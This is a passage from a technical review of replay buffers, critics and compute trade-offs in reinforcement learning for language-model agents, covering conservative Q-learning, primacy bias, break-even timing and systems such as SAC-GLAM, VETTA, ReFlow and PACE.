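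*The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) tests how much an agent benefits from choosing its own actions. It pairs an ordinary Atari agent with a passive one that has the same network architecture and trains on the same stream of data but never chooses an action. The active agent learned to play, but the passive agent generally did not. In about 12 of 57 games, the passive agent greatly overestimated the value of some actions, and the errors grew as training went on. It did badly in many more games than that, so overestimation cannot be the only reason it failed.

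Evidence from language models is less direct. Overrated messages would explain ArCHer's failure on recorded games, but the failure alone does not prove that they caused it. Overrating could be a greater danger with free text, because the actor can produce far more untried messages than an Atari agent has actions.

### Paired critics, pessimism and fresh data

Training two critics and using the lower of their estimates reduces the bias without new data. If the critics make independent errors in the example above, the lower estimate for a command is 0.6 one time in four. The highest of the four lower estimates then averages 0.537, so the excess falls from 0.09 to 0.04. But two critics trained on the same buffer can share a mistake about a command that the buffer does not contain, and then taking the lower estimate helps little.

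**Conservative Q-learning** targets untried actions directly. It adds a penalty to the critic's loss:

$$c\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{b\sim\pi}\,Q(s,b) - \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\mathcal{D}}\,Q(s,a)\Big],$$

where $c$ sets its strength. The first term lowers the values of actions that the current policy would choose, and the second raises the values of recorded ones. An untried action then needs strong support from similar cases to look attractive. *RankQ* (2026) points out that nothing limits this pessimism, so long training can push the values of good untried actions far too low. A later variant, Cal-QL, prevents excessive suppression by not pushing values below a reference level. *SMAC* (2026) lists two other common remedies, which are to keep the actor close to the recorded behaviour and to keep untried actions out of the critic's targets. Each of these makes it harder for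 the agent to improve on its data.

If the agent is still interacting with its environment, a less restrictive option is to put fresh data in every batch. With uniform sampling alone, a new record that would correct the critic may go unused for many updates. With SAC-GLAM's buffer of 100,000 steps and batch size of 256, a given record enters a batch about once in 390 updates. The agent will probably repeat its mistake and add more such records in the meantime, but the actor keeps following the wrong estimate until the critic has trained on enough of them. Reserving part of each batch for the latest steps shortens the delay. NLAC's replay version did this, though its critic does not estimate a numerical $Q$.

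### Training too often on early data

The **replay ratio** is the number of gradient updates per step in the environment. Raising it gets more learning out of each step but repeats early experience many times. Suppose a buffer keeps every step, and the program makes one update per step on a uniformly drawn batch. By step $T$, the average number of times it has used step $i$ is proportional to $\ln(T/i)$. After 100,000 steps, it has used the 1,000th step 6.6 times as often as the 50,000th, on average.

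*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes two related problems that can follow. Nikishin and colleagues found in 2022 that a network may overfit to its first experiences and then learn poorly from better data, which they called **primacy bias**. Other researchers found a broader **loss of plasticity**, in which a network gradually loses the ability to change its predictions. Some of its units stop responding to any input, its weights grow, and its internal features become less varied. A common remedy is to reinitialise the last layers from time to time but keep the buffer, so that the network forgets what it overfitted to and relearns from all the data.

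*Sample-efficient LLM Optimization with Reset Replay* (2025) provides some evidence of this in language models. It tracked **dormant neurons**, whose activity hardly varies from one token to the next. Under heavy replay, the share of dormant neurons rose and the weights moved further and further from their initial values. Periodic resets limited both effects.

For LLM agents that act over several turns, the risk of overfitting to replayed data is still mostly inferred from other settings. MAGELLAN's long run made too few updates per step to test a high replay ratio. In FreshPER, replay without decay performed poorly. Overfitting may have contributed, but stale data could explain the result equally well.

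Training on fresh data does not remove every form of primacy bias, because a language model starts with tendencies learned in pre-training. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) examines this in a toy image-classification task. After pre-training on unbalanced data, the network had poor features for rare classes, and it explored those classes too little during later reinforcement learning.

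Resets are also harder to use on a pre-trained actor. Reinitialising its last layers would destroy its command of language, so a reset has to move the weights back towards an earlier version of the model, which also undoes some useful learning. A critic's output layer is easier to reset because it contains nothing from pre-training, but the critic would then need another warm-up.

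## When does saving rollouts save time and compute?

Replay reduces the number of episodes an agent needs, but it usually adds gradient updates, and an off-policy method also has to train a critic. Replay therefore saves time overall only when episodes are slow enough that running fewer of them saves more time than the extra training takes.

Papers measure efficiency in three ways. **Environment steps** count interactions with the game, website or test suite. **Wall-clock time** is how long training takes from start to finish. **Total compute** is the work done by all the machines, usually given in GPU-hours. A method can improve one of these and worsen another. For example, SAC-GLAM without relabelling needed fewer environment steps than PPO but more wall-clock time.

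### A break-even point

If a program alternates between collecting episodes and training on them, the total time is roughly

$$T = N(g + e) + U(a + c).$$

Here $N$ is the number of episodes, $g$ is the time the model spends writing in each one, and $e$ is the time the environment takes to respond. Both $g$ and $e$ are divided by the number of episodes running at once. $U$ is the number of updates, and each update takes time $a$ for the actor and $c$ for the critic. GRPO has no critic, so its $c$ is zero.

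Suppose a GRPO-style method needs 20,000 episodes and 1,000 updates of 20 seconds each. An off-policy method needs half as many episodes but twice as many updates, and its critic adds 15 seconds to each update. Updates take 20,000 seconds in total for the first method and 70,000 for the second. The off-policy method therefore needs 50,000 more seconds for updates but runs 10,000 fewer episodes, so it saves time overall only if an episode takes more than 5 seconds. These numbers are invented, but the same calculation works with measured ones.

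| Environment | Average time per finished episode | On-policy total | Off-policy total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast text game | 0.5 seconds | 8 hours | 21 hours |
| Software task, 60 running at once | 20 seconds | 117 hours | 75 hours |
| Software task, 600 running at once | 2 seconds | 17 hours | 25 hours |

Each software task takes 20 minutes, so with 60 running at once, one finishes every 20 seconds on average. With 600 running at once, the on-policy method becomes faster than the off-policy one. But its 20,000 episodes take about 6,700 machine-hours however many run at once, and the off-policy method needs half as many hours. A team that rents its machines by the hour might prefer the off-policy method even when it finishes later.

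Long reasoning adds both wall-clock time and GPU time. A slow environment adds a lot of wall-clock time but little GPU time, because the GPU can generate text for another agent while, for example, a test suite runs.

In asynchronous training, collection and training run at the same time on separate GPUs, so the total time is close to the longer of the two instead of their sum. If training is already slower, collecting fewer episodes saves no time unless some of the collection GPUs switch to training.

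### Where SAC-GLAM's extra time went

In the SAC-GLAM experiments, PPO made 128 gradient steps for every 2,048 game steps. SAC made two gradient steps per update interval of 32, which also comes to 128 if the interval counts single game steps. The published settings do not give the unit, which matters because 32 copies of the game ran in parallel. If the interval instead counted one step in all 32 copies as a single unit, SAC would have made only 4 gradient steps per 2,048 game steps and should have been much faster than PPO, but it was slower.

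*Grounding LLMs as Autotelic Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Romac, 2026), the doctoral thesis of one of SAC-GLAM's developers, also supports the single-step reading. Romac explains that SAC can draw batches larger than the number of new steps since the last update. A batch of 256 is larger than the 32 new steps under the single-step reading but smaller than the 1,024 under the other.

On this reading, each algorithm made about 25,000 gradient steps over 400,000 game steps and used each recorded step 16 times on average. PPO makes all 16 uses within one round, while SAC spreads them over the roughly 6,250 updates during which a step stays in the buffer. SAC's better sample efficiency therefore did not come from more updates or heavier reuse.

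Romac attributes SAC's slowness to computing gradients on large batches, but PPO processed just as many examples. So either each of SAC's gradient steps took longer, or the program spent the extra time on something else.

By a rough count, the gradient steps seem to account for much of the difference. With eight legal commands, a PPO batch of 256 situations requires forward and backward passes on 2,048 pairs of prompt and command. SAC does the same for its actor. It also runs both passes on 256 pairs to train the critic, and forward passes only on another 2,048 to compute the critic's targets. If a backward pass takes twice as much work as a forward pass, SAC's gradient step takes about 1.5 times as much work as PPO's, or about 1.8 times if the slow-moving target critic needs its own pass through the language model. SAC may also have lost some time by switching between playing and training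 after every move, while PPO switched only once every 64 moves.

We can use the lower figure to ask how many game steps SAC must save. Let $r$ be the time to collect one game step and $u$ the training time that PPO spends per game step. If SAC needs a fraction $f$ of PPO's steps to reach the same success rate, it is faster when

$$f\,(r + 1.5u) < r + u.$$

In an instant simulator, where $r = 0$, SAC must use less than 67% of PPO's steps to save time. If collecting a step takes ten times as long as training on it, the threshold rises to 95%. SAC-GLAM had better sample efficiency but slower training, so a similar method could save both steps and time on a slow website.

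Relabelling adds successes to each batch without making it larger, which may be why SAC-GLAM matched PPO's training time only with HER.

SAC and PPO also responded differently to extra training. In a simplified version of the game, Romac found that SAC benefited from frequent updates with several batches each, though they made training slower. PPO levelled off at a worse policy when it updated every 1,024 steps, and became unstable when it made 32 passes over each batch. A developer with spare GPUs and a slow environment can therefore use extra computation to reduce environment interaction much more with SAC than with PPO.

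Gaven and colleagues updated MAGELLAN a quarter as often as SAC-GLAM. If the interval again counts single steps, the program used each recorded step about four times. According to Romac, a run of 500,000 episodes took 80 GPU-hours, or about 0.6 GPU-seconds per episode, including training. When episodes take so little time, saving them gains little.

### How much of training goes to rollouts?

Large language models run more slowly than the small model in these text games, and they write much longer messages. *ReFlow*, a 2026 paper on a training system with replay, cites an estimate that generating rollouts can take about 80% of training time, and adds that multi-turn agents make this worse. If a method halves the number of rollouts in such a system, generating them takes 40% of the original time instead of 80%. The rest of training can then triple, from 20% to 60% of the original time, before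 the saving disappears. If rollouts took only 20% of the time, the rest of training could grow by only an eighth.

GPUs can spend much of the collection time waiting for slow episodes. Suppose nine out of ten episodes take 10 minutes and the tenth takes an hour. The average is 15 minutes, but a batch of 64 episodes almost always includes a slow one. A synchronous trainer then has to wait the full hour, and the GPUs assigned to the quick episodes are idle for most of it. In tests with a 4-billion-parameter model on eight GPUs, *ReFlow* found that GPUs could be idle for up to 60% of a training step, depending on how the system divided them between generation and training.

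Asynchronous training reduces this waiting but does not remove it. The table shows idle time in an existing asynchronous system, VeRL-async, and in ReFlow, both training on mathematics.

| Model and hardware | GPUs | VeRL-async | ReFlow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, 32 GPUs | Training | 55.8% | 15.5% |
| | Generating | 3.5% | 0.2% |
| 14 billion parameters, 64 GPUs | Training | 46.5% | 15.8% |
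| | Generating | 8.4% | 0.4% |

In VeRL-async, the GPUs that generated text were almost always busy, while those that trained the model spent about half their time waiting for data. Extra updates on old data could have used that idle time without making training longer.

None of these figures isolates the time spent waiting for an environment. For agents, tool calls can take longer than generating text, so a system that predicts an episode's duration from the length of its text can be badly wrong. Developers applying the formula to a web or software agent will have to measure $g$ and $e$ separately.

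### The cost of a critic

Training a critic takes memory as well as time. With the common Adam optimiser and mixed-precision arithmetic, training takes about 16 bytes per parameter for the weights, the gradients and the optimiser's running averages. A 7-billion-parameter actor therefore needs about 112 gigabytes, not counting the memory for processing text. A critic of the same size needs another 112, which can mean twice as many GPUs. Yang and colleagues found in their survey that critic-free methods dominate current practice, and this extra memory probably helps explain why.

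SAC-GLAM avoids most of the extra memory because its Q-head shares the actor's network and adds about 2 million weights, less than 1% of the language model's size. It saves much less time, since every command still needs its own pass through the model.

Romac tested two designs that use less compute. One scores all the commands from a single pass over the prompt, and the other trains only the head, without sending the critic's gradients into the language model. Both performed worse than the full design, but each comparison used only two seeds.

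Another option is a separate, much shallower critic. *VETTA* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) builds one from the same pre-trained model as the actor, keeping only the first two of its 28 layers. For a 7-billion-parameter model, that leaves roughly one billion parameters, about half of them in the table that converts tokens into vectors. Training this critic would take about 16 gigabytes of memory, instead of 112 for a full-size critic.

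One experiment compared critics with 2, 8 and 28 layers, using a 1.5-billion-parameter actor, on WebShop and on ALFWorld, a text-based set of household tasks. The two-layer critic reduced typical critic computation time by about 87% on ALFWorld and 91% on WebShop, and its agents succeeded more often than those trained with the full 28-layer critic. The error bars cover only repeated evaluations of each trained model, so the higher success rates may partly reflect random variation between training runs, but the time savings are too large for that variation to matter.

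VETTA's critic also predicts returns at two levels, before each message and before each token. It combines the resulting advantages for token $j$ of message $k$ as

$$A_{k,j} = A^{\text{turn}}_k + \alpha\big(A^{\text{token}}_{k,j} - \bar{A}^{\text{token}}_k\big),$$

where the bar marks the average over the message and $\alpha$ sets how much the differences between tokens count. Suppose a message has an advantage of 0.2, and its two tokens have token-level advantages of 0.5 and 0.1. With $\alpha = 1$, they receive 0.4 and 0. The message as a whole keeps its advantage of 0.2, but the first token gets all the credit. In preliminary tests, an agent trained with credit at both levels did better on average than agents trained with either level alone. This suggests that the dispute over whether critics should score tokens or turns may not require choosing one.

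Chen and colleagues trained with PPO on fresh data, so their critic only had to supply a baseline. An off-policy $Q$ has to rank possible actions, and Digi-Q's small critic could not do this well unless it was built on a fine-tuned vision-language model. A shallow $Q$ might work for short commands, but the VETTA experiments did not test this.

### The cost of several attempts per task

GRPO avoids the memory and time a critic would need, but it requires several attempts at each prompt. *ReFlow* notes that this puts more of the load on rollout generation.

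The cost is easy to overstate. If a batch has room for 64 episodes, GRPO can use eight attempts at each of eight tasks, while a method with a critic can use one attempt at each of 64. Both generate 64 episodes. GRPO's real disadvantages are that it sees fewer tasks and that some groups teach it nothing. If the agent succeeds with probability $p$, the chance that all $G$ attempts get the same result is

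$$p^G + (1-p)^G.$$

The chance that all eight rollouts in a group fail is 10% when $p = 0.25$, 43% when $p = 0.1$ and 66% when $p = 0.05$. For 20-minute software tasks with a 5% success rate, a group takes 160 minutes of machine time and has a two-in-three chance of giving no learning signal. The waste is greatest at the start of training on hard tasks, but a new critic is also least accurate then, which is why Li2SAO uses groups first and its critic later.

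An agent may not be able to repeat a task that involves real customers or live websites, because sending an e-mail or buying a ticket changes the situation for the next attempt. Developers can use a simulated customer or a copy of the website, but either may behave differently from the real one.

A critic can learn from one attempt at each task. S3AC's critic helped its 35-billion-parameter model most in this setting. A critic may therefore be worth using when tasks cannot be repeated, even if it saves no computing time.

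### When replay shortens training

ReFlow is designed to shorten training by replaying episodes. Its generating GPUs continuously add finished episodes to a buffer. When too few new episodes are ready, the trainer fills the rest of the batch with ones it has already used instead of waiting. In the experiments, replayed episodes were limited to half of each batch and counted half as much as new ones. The system discarded any episode generated by weights more than one version old.

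*ReFlow* derives a simple rule for how much influence replay should have. Let $\alpha$ now be replay's share of the update. If the errors in the gradients from new and replayed data are uncorrelated, a bound on the expected squared error is

$$(1-\alpha)^2 v_F + \alpha^2\,(v_R + \Delta^2),$$

where $v_F$ and $v_R$ are the variances of the gradients from new and replayed data, and $\Delta$ is a limit on replay's bias. The best share is

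$$\alpha = \frac{v_F}{v_F + v_R + \Delta^2},$$

as long as the batch contains enough replayed data. If both variances are 1 and the squared bias is 2, the best share is a quarter, and the bound falls from 1 to 0.75. A third more new data would have the same effect on the variance. With half replay, the bound rises to 1 again and the benefit disappears. With ReFlow's settings, replay's share can be at most about a third.

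The table compares ReFlow's training throughput with that of three other systems, one synchronous and two asynchronous. Each range covers different baselines and numbers of GPUs.

| Task | Model size | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, single answer | 8 billion | 1.56–2.06 |
| | 14 billion | 1.32–1.63 |
| | 32 billion | 1.19–1.57 |
| Programming over several turns | 4 billion | 1.07–1.92 |
| | 8 billion | 1.17–1.67 |
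| | 14 billion | 1.36–1.71 |
| Mathematics with a code tool | 8 billion | 1.31–1.82 |

Throughput here means tokens processed by the trainer per second. Replayed tokens count as much as new ones, so a system could raise its throughput by repeating useless data. Wall-clock time is better evidence. ReFlow reached rewards comparable to the baselines' in less time, both with an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics and with a 4-billion-parameter programming agent. These rewards were measured during training, not on held-out tasks.

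Replay accounts for only part of ReFlow's gains. ReFlow also schedules generation more efficiently, which raised generation speed by 10% in one test, and it moves GPUs between generation and training as the load changes. Moving GPUs helps because replay reduces the need for new rollouts, which can make training the bottleneck. On 32 GPUs, changing the split took 6 to 9 seconds, while restarting the software took nearly four minutes.

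Simpler forms of replay can make training slower. Reusing a fixed share of the previous step's episodes made a 4-billion-parameter model learn more slowly and perform worse at the end of training. *ReFlow* also reports that RePO's extra updates on stored rollouts increase training time by about 15%. RePO sometimes improves a model more than GRPO does, but the extra improvement has to make up for the longer run.

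When generation is faster than training, discarding finished episodes can save time. In their study of where policy lag accumulates, Li and colleagues found that surplus episodes piled up in a queue and grew stale, and didn't speed up a trainer that was already busy. Their method, PACE, sets a target queue length and discards episodes when the queue exceeds it. With 300 finished episodes and a target of 200, for example, it aims to discard a third. It is more likely to drop episodes that have waited a long time. It is also more likely to drop those generated over many model updates, if the model's probabilities for their early tokens have changed a lot.

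On six mathematics benchmarks, PACE's average accuracy was 18.7% higher than that of unfiltered asynchronous training for the same wall-clock time. PACE also matched synchronous training with 47.1% less GPU time, and it did better than both on mathematics with tools over several turns. It saves time by discarding rollouts that the system has already generated, which wastes environment steps. This is sensible for mathematics problems, where another attempt takes only GPU time, but a poor choice for an agent whose every episode tries a customer's patience or uses a paid web service.
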